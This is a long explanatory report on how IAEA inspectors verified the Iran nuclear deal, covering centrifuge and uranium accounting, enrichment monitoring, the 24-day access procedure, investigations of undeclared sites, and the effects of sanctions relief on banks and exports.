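Counting rotors made a secret enrichment plant harder to equip, even if inspectors did not know where it was. A plant that made one significant quantity a year from natural uranium would need about 6,000 IR-1 centrifuges, each with its own rotor. Iran could not take the rotors from its declared workshops without creating a discrepancy in the inspectors' count. It would have had to set up a second workshop, with its own machines, metal or fibre, and skilled staff. Exporting countries control flow-forming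 and filament-winding machines as dual-use items, so Iran would have had to request permission to buy them through the procurement channel or smuggle them.

Iran also had little excuse for making new IR-1 rotors. It stored its surplus centrifuges under seal in a hall at Natanz, and could take one out only to replace a machine that the IAEA agreed had failed. In the three months before the IAEA's May 2019 report, it took out 52. At that rate, the roughly 12,000 spare IR-1s would have lasted more than fifty years. The deal allowed Iran to resume making IR-1s only when the stock fell to 500, and it had not done so by 2019.

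The weakness was the starting point, because inspectors had been shut out of the workshops from 2006 until the interim accord of 2013, and Iran supplied the first inventory itself. Inspectors could check it against the machines they saw and the records Iran gave them, but rotors made and hidden in those years might never have appeared on it.

### Inside Natanz

The deal allowed inspectors to enter the enrichment halls at Natanz every day, on request, for fifteen years. They also had daily access to Fordow. To make weapon-grade uranium efficiently, Iran would have needed to change the pipework between cascades, and inspectors who knew the approved layout could see such changes.

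The level of enrichment is invisible, however. Inspectors used to take gas samples and ship them to the IAEA's laboratories in Austria, and an answer could take three weeks or longer. Before Implementation Day the IAEA installed an online enrichment monitor, which, according to the US Department of Energy, American national laboratories had developed. A detector on the pipe that carries gas from the cascades counts the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off. The count alone is not enough, because it rises when the gas is richer but also when there is more of it. Other sensors therefore measure the pressure and temperature, from which a computer works out the amount of gas. The calculation is essentially

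E = k · C · T / P

where E is the enrichment level, C the gamma count from the gas, T its absolute temperature, P its pressure, and k a constant set by calibration. If pressure and temperature stay the same while enrichment rises from 3.67% to 5%, the count goes up by 36%.

A false pressure reading could hide this. If the gauge read 36% too high, gas enriched to 5% would look like gas at 3.67%. Los Alamos National Laboratory, which helped develop the monitor, acknowledges that the pressure readings generally come from instruments the plant's operator controls. The IAEA describes a more protected arrangement at Natanz, where all the monitor's components were in sealed boxes joined by special tubing, with paint that would show any tampering. The monitor could run on batteries and encrypted its data. Inspectors also kept taking some samples, a slower but more precise method, and a false pressure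 reading would have made the monitor's results disagree with the samples.

Iran agreed to have the readings sent automatically to an IAEA office at each nuclear site, but the deal did not provide for a live link to Vienna. The electronic seals also reported their condition to inspectors within the site, not to Vienna. A common type sends pulses of light around a loop of optical fibre threaded through a latch, and records the time if anyone opens the loop. Inspectors have to remove an ordinary metal seal to examine it, and can tell that someone broke it but not when.

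Cameras covered places where little was supposed to happen, such as the storage hall, so that unexplained movement would stand out. By early 2018 the IAEA had about 2,000 seals in Iran and was collecting hundreds of thousands of images a day there, about half of its surveillance images worldwide.

Seals, cameras and visits together gave the IAEA continuity of knowledge, an unbroken record of what has happened to an item since inspectors last verified it. A later count cannot fill a gap in that record. If the cameras in a rotor workshop stop recording for a month, inspectors can still count the rotors in the building, but not any that left during that month. Iran took advantage of this when it began removing cameras after the deal broke down.

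The new monitor's speed mattered less in 2016 than it would if Iran had a large stock of uranium enriched to 60%. In the three weeks a laboratory sample took, 5,060 IR-1 centrifuges could do only about 6% of the work needed for a significant quantity. Starting from a large stock at 60%, the same machines would finish before the result arrived.

### Where the one-year estimate came from

Uranium makes up about two thirds of the weight of uranium hexafluoride, so the 300 kg cap allowed Iran 202.8 kg of uranium. At 3.67% enrichment, that contained about 7.4 kg of uranium-235, less than a third of the 25 kg in a significant quantity. Because enrichment leaves some uranium-235 in the waste, the whole stock would have yielded only about a quarter of a significant quantity at 90%. Iran would have had to make the rest from natural uranium, which takes nearly four times as much enrichment work per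 kilogram as starting from the 3.67% stock.

The table combines this limit with the limit on centrifuges, using the same formula as before and again assuming 0.9 units of work per machine per year. The lower row assumes that all 19,000 centrifuges installed in 2013 were running as IR-1s, which overstates Iran's enrichment capacity because many were not running.

| Breakout time | Stock of 202.8 kg | Stock of 840 kg or more |
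|---|---|---|
| 5,060 centrifuges | about 12 months | about 4 months |
| 19,000 centrifuges | about 3 months | about 1 month |

With only one of the two limits, Iran would have been three or four months from a significant quantity. American officials could promise a year only because both limits applied, and Iran could shorten that time by breaking either one.

Some critics thought the one-year estimate was too long. Alan Kuperman, a political scientist at the University of Texas, argued in June 2015 that it should be about three months, partly because a skilled designer needs much less than 25 kg of uranium-235. By the formula, a bomb with half as much would take under five months, because the permitted stock would then cover a larger share of the work. This is a fair objection to the one-year figure, but it applies equally to the estimates from before the deal, so the limits still lengthened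 breakout times several times over.

Another objection was that Iran could reconnect the roughly 1,000 IR-2m centrifuges it had in storage. If each did four or five units of work a year, this would about double Iran's capacity and cut its breakout time from a year to about six months, plus installation time. Cameras and seals would have exposed the attempt quickly but could not have prevented it.

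Albright and Stricker pointed out that the Joint Commission had agreed, at first in secret, not to count some enriched uranium towards the cap because Iran could not easily recover it. In February 2017 the counted stock was 101.7 kg. Another 99.9 kg was stuck in equipment at a fuel-powder plant in Isfahan, and Albright and Stricker crudely estimated that waste held 50 to 100 kg more. By that estimate, Iran had about 250 to 300 kg in total, up to 50% more than the cap allowed.

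They were right that the exemptions could shorten breakout, but not by much. An extra 50 to 100 kg of uranium, if all of it was enriched to 3.67%, would save 5,060 centrifuges about three to five weeks, minus the time needed to extract it from pipes and waste. The secrecy was harder to justify, because outsiders had been checking the one-year estimate against a cap that the parties had quietly redefined.

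### What the inspectors found

From its first report in February 2016 to its May 2019 report, the IAEA found that Iran was keeping to the main limits. Iran had no more than 5,060 centrifuges installed in the main plant at Natanz, did not enrich above 3.67%, kept its counted stock of enriched uranium under the cap, and had no nuclear material at Fordow. Inspectors received the daily access they asked for. By early 2018, they had also made more than 60 visits under the Additional Protocol since Implementation Day, according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA confirms Iranian cooperation*.

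Heavy water was the exception. Most of the figures below come from the IAEA's quarterly reports, starting with *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016).

| Date | Heavy water in Iran (tonnes; 130 allowed) | Counted enriched uranium (kg; 202.8 allowed) |
|---|---|---|
| February 2016 | 130.9 | Under the cap; no figure published |
| August 2016 | 126.5 | Under the cap; no figure published |
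| November 2016 | 130.1 | No figure published |
| February 2017 | 124.2 | 101.7 |
| May 2019 | 125.2 | 174.1 |

Iran's stock of heavy water exceeded 130 tonnes twice, first by 0.9 tonnes and then by 0.1. Iran shipped 20 tonnes abroad within a week of the first measurement, in February 2016, and 11 tonnes that November, after the second. JURIST's *IAEA* (2016) reported that Yukiya Amano, the IAEA's director general, said after the second episode that Iran should avoid such situations "in order to maintain international confidence".

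The excess mattered little physically, because heavy water is useful for making plutonium only with a suitable reactor, and Iran had removed the core vessel of the one at Arak and disabled it with concrete. Critics worried about the response. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank opposed to the deal, complained in *IAEA Takes a Light Touch on Iran’s Heavy Water* (2016) that the IAEA had reported Iran back under the limit before verifying how much heavy water had left. Albright and Stricker added that the 11 tonnes had gone to Oman, where Iran still owned them. Including those, Iran had 135.2 tonnes in February 2017.

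Iran and the United States disagreed about whether the deal limited Iran's stock of heavy water. In March 2017 Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, Reza Najafi, said that Iran did not have to ship out surplus heavy water before it found a buyer. An American official, Andrew Schofer, replied that Iran clearly could not accumulate more than 130 tonnes (both reported in Arms Control Today's *IAEA Provides More Detail on Iran* (2017)). The deal's wording partly supports Najafi. Annex I commits Iran to hold "no more than" 300 kg of enriched hexafluoride, but on heavy water it only estimates Iran's needs at 130 tonnes and requires Iran to make the surplus available for export. The IAEA still treated 130 tonnes as a limit, and in practice Iran moved the surplus abroad.

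Research on newer centrifuges raised a similar question. By May 2019 Iran had installed up to 33 IR-6 machines and was testing up to ten of them with uranium. The deal allowed tests on "intermediate cascades" at that stage, and on up to 30 machines only from 2024. The IAEA reported that technical discussions were continuing. Albright and Stricker also relayed allegations that Iran had used quality checks at Kalaye Electric, the centrifuge company on the old sanctions list, to run more mechanical tests than the deal permitted, but the IAEA reported no breach there.

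On 1 July 2019 inspectors verified that the enriched stock had passed the cap, according to the IAEA's *July 2019 Board Report* (2019). Press TV (2019), an Iranian state broadcaster, reported from an IAEA document that the stock was 241.6 kg by the end of August and that Iran was enriching to 4.5%. Inspectors measured these breaches promptly, but Iran had announced in May that it would stop observing some limits. Their record at the declared sites is therefore good evidence that they could track quantities closely, but weaker evidence that they would have caught a careful attempt to deceive them, since no such attempt there is known from these years.

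### Inspectors and money

Amano said in 2018 that inspectors were spending 3,000 calendar days a year in Iran, twice as many as in 2013. That is about eight people in the country on an average day, not all of them at work, because the IAEA's count includes travel and rest. The deal called for a pool of 130 to 150 inspectors whom Iran had approved in advance. Iran would generally accept only nationals of countries with which it had diplomatic relations, which ruled out Americans.

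Experienced staff were scarce. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress, reported in early 2016 that the IAEA planned to move 18 experienced inspectors from other divisions to its Iran team and train replacements (GAO). In March 2016 the team became a permanent office.

The IAEA estimated that verifying the deal would add €9.2 million a year to the cost of ordinary safeguards, with €3.0 million for the Additional Protocol and €6.2 million for the deal's own measures. Before the deal, Iran had taken up about 12% of the IAEA's verification budget, which was about $145 million in 2014, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Funding Inspections Under the Iran Deal*. The Carnegie Endowment (2016) described Iran as the most expensive country to inspect after Japan, which has a far larger nuclear industry.

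The sum was small, but its funding was insecure. Donations from member states covered the whole €9.2 million in 2016. From 2017 the regular budget was to pay for the Protocol and the inspectors, but the remaining €4.0 million, for the deal's other measures, still depended on donations. By May 2019 governments had pledged €5.0 million for that year and beyond, enough to cover those measures for a little over one year.

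### The quarrel over thin reports

Before 2016 the IAEA published detailed figures on Iran's enriched uranium stock and centrifuges. Its first report under the deal said only that the stock had not exceeded 300 kg. Olli Heinonen, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, was among the experts who objected, according to The Algemeiner's *International Atomic Energy Chief* (2016). Without these figures, people outside the IAEA and the governments concerned could not judge how close Iran was to a limit or calculate a breakout time themselves.

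In March 2016, IAEA Director-General Yukiya Amano said "the basis of reporting is different," in remarks reproduced in Iran Watch's *IAEA Director-General Yukiya Amano Comments on IAEA's Reporting Requirements on Iran* (2016). His earlier reports had responded to Security Council and IAEA board resolutions that no longer applied, and Resolution 2231 asked him for regular updates on Iran's commitments. An Associated Press story archived by News Sniffer reported that the United States, Britain, France and Germany wanted more detail in the reports, Russia and China found them balanced, and Iran found them excessive.

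Amano was right that his mandate had changed, but he could still publish more under it. In February 2017, under the same resolution, he reported the size of the enriched uranium stock for the first time since the deal took effect. He attributed the change to the Joint Commission's clarifications of what counted towards the cap. Schofer welcomed the detail. Najafi asked for reports "as concise as possible" and objected to the release of confidential safeguards information. States have a legitimate interest in that confidentiality because they give inspectors commercial and technical secrets, but the total weight of a stock reveals little about how a plant works.

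Albright and Stricker called the new report an improvement but also asked for figures on the exempted uranium, the quarterly output of Natanz, the heavy water held abroad, and the number of rotors Iran had made. In May 2019 the IAEA was publishing the counted stock by chemical form, but still gave no figure for the exempted uranium or the rotors.

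## What could inspectors do about a place Iran had not declared?

Counting rotors and uranium made a secret plant harder to supply, but inspectors had to visit a particular warehouse or army base to find out whether anything was hidden there. The Additional Protocol already let them request access, and the deal added a deadline for resolving any Iranian objection.

### From a suspicion to a visit

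Under the Protocol, the IAEA can question a state when its declarations do not match other information. It can then ask to visit an undeclared place, normally with at least 24 hours' notice, and must give its reasons. Military sites are not exempt, though the state may protect secrets, for instance by covering equipment. A state that says it cannot provide access must try to satisfy the IAEA by other means. The Protocol sets no deadline for resolving such disputes.

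The negotiators set one in Section Q of the deal's nuclear annex, which the UN Security Council published with Resolution 2231.

| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before the clock starts | The IAEA tells Iran the basis for its concern and asks for an explanation |
| 0 | If the explanation does not settle the matter, the IAEA requests access in writing, with reasons and relevant information |
| 1 to 14 | Iran grants access, or the two sides try to agree on another way to settle the concern |
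| 15 to 21 | The Joint Commission consults and can advise on the "necessary means" of resolving the matter |
| 22 to 24 | Iran carries out those means |

The exchange before day 0 had no time limit, but the IAEA decided when to move on to a formal request. INSS, an Israeli security institute, pointed out that only the IAEA could start the process. A government with evidence of a secret site had to convince the inspectors first.

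Section Q also applied to activities that broke the deal without involving nuclear material. Iran had promised not to work on computer models of nuclear explosions or on certain neutron sources, and not to work on explosive systems that detonate at many points at once without the Joint Commission's approval. A weapons designer can do much of this work without uranium, so ordinary safeguards hardly cover it.

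### Five votes out of eight

China, France, Germany, Iran, Russia, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU each had one vote in the Joint Commission. Most of its decisions needed consensus, but under the EEAS's *JCPOA Annex IV* five votes in favour were enough in a dispute over access. Four members had to withhold their support to block a decision, so Iran could not do it even with Russia and China. Staying away did not help either, because there was no quorum requirement. Iran Watch's *How Will Inspections Work in Iran under the Nuclear Deal?* also concludes that the three would have needed a Western vote.

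However, if Iran, Russia and China all opposed a visit, it needed the votes of all five other Commission members. When the United States left in May 2018, only four of those five remained, and the deal did not lower the threshold for a smaller Commission. From then on, Iran, Russia and China could have blocked access by voting together.

Supporters and critics also disagreed about what a vote would achieve. *Verification Under the Iran Deal*, by NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group that supported the agreement, called the Commission's decisions binding. The Carnegie Endowment (2015) drew attention to the weaker word "advise". Iran was to carry out whatever the Commission decided, but the Commission could choose something less than a visit. The IAEA was not a party to the deal and kept its own rights under the safeguards agreement and the Protocol, so it could keep asking for access.

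If Iran still refused access after day 24, the other parties would have to accuse it of breaking the deal. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Iran Deal Limits Inspectors’ Access to Suspicious Sites* added 30 days for that dispute and concluded that Iran could delay inspectors for 54 days before it risked sanctions.

### The closed inquiry and Parchin

The negotiators already had an example of open-ended delay. Since early 2012 the IAEA had been asking to see a building at Parchin, a military complex near Tehran. Intelligence from other governments suggested that Iran had tested explosives for a weapon there, in a large steel chamber. While the inspectors waited, satellite images showed Iran clearing soil and refurbishing the building.

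Parchin was part of a wider inquiry into what diplomats called the "possible military dimensions" of Iran's programme. The deal required Iran to complete the steps in a separate roadmap for this inquiry, but not to give answers that satisfied the IAEA. In September 2015 Iranian technicians took the samples at Parchin themselves while the IAEA monitored them. Critics called this self-inspection. The IAEA replied that its procedures ensured that the samples were genuine, and Amano visited the building, which was empty and recently renovated. The samples contained two particles of processed natural uranium, too few to establish that Iran had used nuclear material there. The IAEA also rejected Iran's claim that the building had been a chemical store and said the alterations had seriously undermined its work.

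In its final assessment in December 2015, the IAEA concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, and that some activities had continued afterwards. It found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some technical skills, and it found no credible signs of the work after 2009. The IAEA's board closed the inquiry on 15 December, and sanctions relief followed a month later.

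Closing it allowed the deal to start. But Iran had never admitted to a weapons programme, so inspectors had no agreed list of the people, workshops and equipment involved. They would have needed one to check that the work had not resumed.

### The archive and the warehouse

In January 2018 Israeli agents broke into a building in Tehran and took about 55,000 pages of documents and a similar number of computer files. Benjamin Netanyahu presented the material on television on 30 April, eight days before the United States left the deal. It described the Amad Plan, the weapons programme that the IAEA had dated to before 2004. Iran called the documents forgeries. Israel shared the material, and the IAEA now holds the whole archive, according to *Analysis of the IAEA’s Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025* (Albright, Burkhard and Stricker, 2025).

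That September Netanyahu told the UN General Assembly that Iran kept a secret nuclear warehouse at another place, Turquzabad, a district of Tehran. The site was at a rug-cleaning plant, according to The Independent, and Iran denied the claim. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019 and found uranium particles that Iran had not accounted for.

During 2019 the IAEA also asked Iran about three sites that dated from the old programme:

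- Lavisan-Shian, in Tehran, a former headquarters of the weapons work.
- Varamin, south-east of Tehran, which the IAEA believes was a small plant for turning uranium ore into other compounds, including uranium hexafluoride.
- A site the IAEA calls Marivan, where it believes Iran tested explosives.

In January 2020 the IAEA asked to visit Varamin and Marivan, and Iran refused until August. On paper, the deal's 24-day procedure would have settled the dispute in February, but nothing on the public record indicates that the IAEA ever used it, there or anywhere else. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the agency put its questions to Iran under the safeguards agreement and the Additional Protocol. When Iran kept refusing, the IAEA took the matter to its board, which called on Iran in June 2020 to cooperate.

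The IAEA had good reason to avoid Section Q. The agency's questions concerned nuclear material that Iran should have declared under its safeguards agreement, a duty that did not depend on the failing deal. By then, the four remaining Western members of the Joint Commission also could not have won a vote against the other three. Because no such vote took place, nobody knows whether Iran would have obeyed one.

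### How the IAEA checked what Israel brought

The IAEA has no spies, and the Bipartisan Policy Center noted that nearly all its evidence on Iran's past weapons research came from national intelligence services. As a result, governments feared that the agency would expose their sources to Iran, and Iran said the agency was repeating fabrications by Iran's enemies. Before the deal, some governments refused to let the IAEA give Iran copies of documents it was asking Iran to explain.

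After 2018 the IAEA checked Israel's claims against evidence from other sources. It bought commercial satellite images, which showed Iran scraping the ground at Turquzabad from early November 2018. It then took environmental samples, a method in which inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and laboratories search the dust for uranium particles, many about a thousandth of a millimetre across. Analysts measure the isotopes in a particle to tell whether its uranium is natural, enriched or depleted. Depleted uranium has lost some of its uranium-235. The Turquzabad samples contained all three kinds. Some of the enriched particles contained uranium-236, which forms in reactors, so they probably came from abroad or from recycled fuel.

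The samples also let the IAEA test Iran's explanations. Iran attributed the traces to contaminated equipment from another site, but the particles at the two places did not match, according to diplomats quoted in The National's *UN finds uranium particles at two Iranian sites in blow to Biden*. The Iran Primer's *Iran and the IAEA* describes an earlier case, in which inspectors found enriched uranium on centrifuges at Natanz in 2003 and Iran said the parts had arrived contaminated from abroad. Components that Pakistan later supplied for comparison largely supported Iran's account of the highly enriched particles.

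Inspectors could also check Iran's uranium accounts without relying on stolen documents. In March 2022 they measured 302.7 kg of natural uranium that Iran had dissolved at Isfahan, much of it waste from experiments at a Tehran laboratory between 1995 and 2000. The waste contained less uranium than Iran had declared in 2003 and 2004. Iran corrected its accounts for Isfahan, but this left uranium missing from the laboratory's records. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA traces the metal used at Lavisan-Shian to about 10 kg that Iran made in those experiments without declaring it.

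In 2025 Iran said its security services had found signs of sabotage behind the contamination. Planted particles could explain the samples, but not the missing uranium or the containers that satellites had photographed coming and going at Turquzabad since 2010. Iran promised in 2023 to account for those containers but had not done so by February 2025.

The IAEA accepted a possible explanation for the depleted uranium found at Marivan and stopped pursuing the question, though it still believed that Iran had prepared nuclear weapons tests there. Dropping one question while keeping its view on the other made the IAEA harder to dismiss as Israel's mouthpiece.

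Sharing intelligence could put the inspection at risk as well as the source. Iran began scraping the Turquzabad site about five weeks after Netanyahu named it in a public speech, and inspectors arrived three months after that. Some containers were taken away intact to an unknown place during 2018, but it is unclear whether the speech prompted this. Albright and colleagues report that the IAEA had conclusive evidence that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA papers, including questions inspectors planned to ask.

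The Bipartisan Policy Center had predicted that governments would not share intelligence with the IAEA if it had to give its evidence to Iran. Section Q required the IAEA to provide only the basis for a concern and "relevant information", so inspectors could have withheld some evidence. Israel did share its evidence with the IAEA, but it had already announced its theft of Iran's nuclear archive and had less to protect than a government with an agent still working inside a secret plant.

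### The finding of June 2025

In November 2024 the IAEA's board asked for a full account of these cases. The resulting report, quoted in Reuters' *IAEA report says Iran had secret activities with undeclared nuclear material* (2025), tied the sites to an "undeclared structured nuclear programme" that Iran had run until the early 2000s. The IAEA could not say whether the missing uranium had been used up, mixed with declared material or hidden.

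On 12 June 2025 the IAEA board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance with its safeguards agreement, and that the agency could not verify that Iran had not diverted nuclear material to weapons. DW reported that 19 of the 35 members voted in favour, Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against, 11 abstained and two did not vote. The board put off the formal report to the Security Council that such a finding calls for, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. The report went to the Council in September 2026, after a vote of 23 to 3 (The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council*).

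Iran argued that the board was reopening the weapons inquiry it had closed in 2015. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern and Focus on Pragmatic Diplomacy* found this unconvincing because the IAEA was now asking where nuclear material had gone. The IAEA must ask this in any country with a safeguards agreement, and Iran still had to account for its uranium after the weapons inquiry closed.

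The quantities were small. Ten kilograms of natural uranium contain about 70 grams of uranium-235, roughly 0.3% of a significant quantity. The board was concerned that Iran's declarations had been incomplete and that Iran had cleaned up sites and given false explanations. The IAEA could not assure anyone that a country's undeclared activities had ended while the country denied they had ever happened. The board did not claim that Iran was building a bomb in 2025.

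### Was 24 days too long?

Before the deal, many in Washington had called for inspections "anytime, anywhere". The Bipartisan Policy Center argued that a warning followed by weeks of argument would give Iran time to remove evidence from a site. President Obama answered that a nuclear plant cannot be easily moved and that nuclear material leaves traces. Later inspections, and some earlier ones, tested both claims.

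| Place | What Iran did before sampling | Time before inspectors took samples | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalaye Electric, Tehran | Refitted the workshop | About 5 months after the first request, in 2003 | Low and highly enriched uranium |
| Lavisan-Shian | Razed the site and removed the rubble | Months after the clearance, in 2004 | No useful evidence |
| Parchin | Cleared soil, refurbished the building | More than 3 years after the first request | Two particles |
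| Turquzabad | Scraped the ground, removed containers | About 3 months after the scraping began | Natural, enriched and depleted uranium |
| Varamin | Demolished most of the buildings | 16 years after the demolition | Processed uranium |
| Marivan | Razed the support area | 7 months after the request for access | Depleted uranium |

Obama was largely right about uranium. Iran had far longer than 24 or even 54 days to clean up each of these places, and sampling still found uranium at most of them. The exception is Lavisan-Shian, where Iran removed the soil as well as the buildings. The table is biased towards failed clean-ups, though, because inspectors visit only places that somebody has told them about.

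Finding traces is also less useful than finding the plant. The particles at Turquzabad proved that uranium or contaminated equipment had been there, but Iran had moved whatever was left. Laboratory work and follow-up questions took much longer than the procedure would have. Inspectors sampled Turquzabad in February 2019, and the IAEA reported the uranium in November, according to The Iran Primer. Samples from Varamin and Marivan took about six months.

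Whether Iran could use the delay to finish making bomb material depended on the uranium it already had. After the 2025 strikes, Olli Heinonen, the IAEA's former safeguards chief, told the London-based broadcaster Iran International that about 1,000 centrifuges in an ordinary workshop could turn Iran's missing uranium into weapon-grade material within days. If each centrifuge did five times the work of an IR-1, the workshop would roughly match the plant that the deal left at Natanz. That plant would need about nine days to make weapon-grade material from 60% uranium, but months from 3.67%. A 24-day delay was therefore tolerable while Iran kept to the limits on its stock, but became dangerous after it began enriching to 60% in 2021.

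The critics' argument is strongest for weapons research that uses no uranium. Engineers can move a computer model in minutes and a high-speed camera in an afternoon, and neither leaves uranium particles behind. A shorter deadline would not have helped much, since even the Protocol's 24 hours is enough to empty an office. Inspectors would have needed documents or a witness. The theft of the archive in 2018 gave them the documents, more than two years after the board had closed its inquiry.

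## Could Iran check that sanctions had really been lifted?

IAEA inspectors reported on Iran's uranium and centrifuges every three months, but nobody had the equivalent job for sanctions relief. Iran had to judge for itself whether the other parties were keeping their commitments, and take any complaint to those same parties.

Iran could check the legal changes, which the EU and the United States published, and it knew its own oil sales and bank balances better than any inspector could. It was harder to judge what it meant when a European bank that was legally free to handle an Iranian payment declined to do so. The agreement between the E3/EU+3 and Iran mentions "access in areas of trade, technology, finance and energy" but sets no amount of trade or number of banks, so Iran could call the refusal a broken promise while the other side called it a business decision.

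### What the relief covered

On Implementation Day the EU ended nearly all its economic and financial sanctions over the nuclear programme. According to the EEAS's *Information Note on the lifting of EU sanctions* (2016), European companies could again buy Iranian oil and gas, insure Iranian trade and open accounts with Iranian banks. Most of those banks could also return to SWIFT, the messaging network that banks use to arrange payments. The EU kept its arms embargo and its restrictions on missile technology.

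American relief was narrower. U.S. primary sanctions forbid Americans to trade with Iran, while secondary sanctions threaten foreign companies with penalties for dealings with Iran that take place entirely outside the United States. The Treasury and State Departments' *Guidance Relating to the Lifting of Certain U.S. Sanctions* (2016) explains that the government lifted secondary sanctions on banking, oil, shipping, metals and car-making, and took many Iranian names off its blacklist. The primary embargo stayed, with exceptions for passenger aircraft, for foreign subsidiaries of American companies, and for imports of carpets and foodstuffs such as pistachios and caviar. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2016) told clients that the embargo remained "with changes only at the margins".

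Sanctions over terrorism, human rights and missiles also stayed in place, and a foreign company could still face penalties for dealing with anyone left on the US blacklist. The US president had only waived the laws behind the secondary sanctions, and he had to renew some of the waivers every 120 days.

### Why banks kept away

A bank in Frankfurt with no American customers could still break the American embargo. American law bars foreigners from knowingly causing the export of goods or services from the United States to Iran. A dollar payment between a German and an Iranian company normally passes through a bank in New York, and processing it counts as exporting a service. Payments in euros avoided this problem, but the bank still had to be sure that no blacklisted person owned a share of the Iranian customer. The Revolutionary Guards were on the blacklist and often worked through companies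 that did not carry their name.

Banks also remembered how large the fines for sanctions violations could be. In 2014 the French bank BNP Paribas agreed to pay the American authorities almost $9 billion for handling payments linked to Sudan, Iran and Cuba. The profit on an Iranian car-parts order was tiny compared with such a fine. In May 2016 Secretary of State John Kerry met European bankers in London to reassure them that legitimate business was allowed. HSBC's chief legal officer, Stuart Levey, who had run sanctions policy at the US Treasury, replied publicly that his bank did not intend to do new business involving Iran. He pointed out that Washington was asking foreign banks to do business with Iran that it still barred American banks from doing.

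Iran's own conduct also gave banks reasons for caution, which would have remained even if the United States had lifted every sanction. The Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that sets standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, had Iran on its blacklist. In June 2016 the Task Force suspended its call for countermeasures while Iran worked through a list of reforms. Iran did not complete the list, partly because hardliners blocked two UN conventions on organised crime and terrorist financing, and the Task Force restored the countermeasures in full in February 2020. Iran also tested missiles and arrested visiting dual nationals during the first months of sanctions relief.

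### A complaints procedure without inspectors

Iran could take a problem with sanctions relief to a working group of the Joint Commission. The JCPOA Joint Commission's *Practical Arrangements for the Working Group on Implementation of Sanctions Lifting* (2016) sets out the steps. The EU coordinator passed Iran's complaint to the government concerned within one working day. That government and Iran then had 30 working days to settle the matter, and the working group had another 30. If Iran then used the deal's general disputes procedure, the Commission, the foreign ministers and an advisory board could take 35 more days. The whole process could take about four months, compared with 24 days for a dispute over inspectors' access.

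The working group's task was to "review and consult". It had no staff to question banks, and under the EEAS annex its discussions were confidential. The Commission handled sanctions complaints by consensus, so the government Iran was complaining about could block a finding against itself. On inspectors' access, by contrast, Iran could be outvoted. If Iran was still dissatisfied after the complaint process, it could stop performing some or all of its own commitments or go to the Security Council, though going to the Council could bring back sanctions on Iran.

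The parties used the Commission to air complaints. In *Problems of JCPOA Implementation Discussed in Vienna Meeting*, the Iranian news agency Tasnim quotes Deputy Foreign Minister Abbas Araghchi as saying that the other members had urged the United States to make banking with Iran easier. In December 2016 Congress extended the Iran Sanctions Act for ten years, and Iran called this a breach. The United States replied that the waivers continued and the extension changed nothing in practice. In July 2020 Iran opened a formal dispute with France, Germany and the United Kingdom. LexBlog's *Iran Triggers Dispute Resolution Mechanism Under JCPOA* (2020) noted that the EU's announcement gave no details of the complaint, so outsiders could not assess it.

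### What Iran gained

The clearest gain was in oil. *Political Agreements and Exporting Activities* (Dadpay and Tabrizy, 2020) reports figures from OPEC, the oil exporters' organisation, and from Iran's central bank. Crude exports fell from 2.5 million barrels a day in 2011 to 1.1 million in 2015, then recovered to 2.1 million in 2017. The table gives the central bank's figures for export earnings. The Iranian year begins in late March, so sanctions relief started near the end of 2015/16.

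| Iranian year | Oil exports ($ billion) | Non-oil exports ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2011/12 | 119.1 | 26.7 |
| 2013/14 | 64.5 | 28.4 |
| 2014/15 | 55.4 | 33.6 |
| 2015/16 | 31.8 | 31.1 |
| 2016/17 | 55.8 | 28.2 |
| 2017/18 | 65.8 | 32.3 |

World oil prices moved too, so the volumes are better evidence than the dollars. They nearly doubled within two years of the deal.

Iran also regained access to money held abroad. *The Economic Dimensions of a Better Iran Deal* (Kahalzadeh, 2025) puts the released reserves at $50–56 billion and says the economy grew by 17% over the next two years. The brief was written for the Quincy Institute, a Washington think tank that favours diplomacy. Iran's central bank governor, Valiollah Seif, put the usable sum nearer $32 billion, and in April 2016 he complained that Iran had gained almost nothing from the deal. The two figures may differ because some of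 the money was already committed to debts and projects. The deal did not make anyone responsible for producing an agreed figure.

Dadpay and Tabrizy tested whether sanctions relief helped exporters outside the oil industry. They compared export growth in 28 industries before and after the summer of 2015, using quarterly data from March 2011 to March 2018 and controlling for output in Iran and China, the exchange rate, imports and each industry's earlier exports. From 552 observations, they estimated that exports grew 9.9 percentage points faster after the agreement, with a standard error of 3.9 points and a likely range of roughly 2 to 18 points.

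That range excludes zero, but the estimate is easy to misread. The study measures growth by taking the change since the same quarter a year earlier and dividing it by four, which gives an average quarterly rate, although a footnote calls it annual. A gain of nearly ten points every quarter would have greatly increased Iran's trade, but the table shows that total non-oil exports hardly changed. Much of this discrepancy arises because the study counts every industry equally. Exports of electronic and computing equipment went from shrinking by 24% to growing by 16%, but they were worth only about $120,000 in a typical quarter. Among the four largest industries, growth slowed in chemicals, refined petroleum and food, and rose only in basic metals. Dadpay and Tabrizy report this pattern and suggest that small exporters had more ground to recover because sanctions had hurt them more.

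Relief reached all 28 industries at once, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with, and other changes in mid-2015 could account for part of the result. The study also had no data on individual firms and covered too short a period to show long-run effects.

Their figures on where these exports went are relevant to the question of the banks. China, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates, India, Afghanistan and Turkey took about three quarters of these exports both before and after the deal. Germany's share was 0.8% in both 2013 and 2017. Iran was selling more oil, but its other exporters had not returned to the European market.

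### Europe's attempt to keep trade going

When the United States restored its secondary sanctions in 2018, the EU forbade its companies to comply with them. But companies with business in America had far more to lose there than in Iran, and the French oil group Total gave up a large Iranian gas project that August. European governments had promised to preserve Iran's oil exports and payment channels, so they tried to build a channel that needed no bank transfers to Iran.

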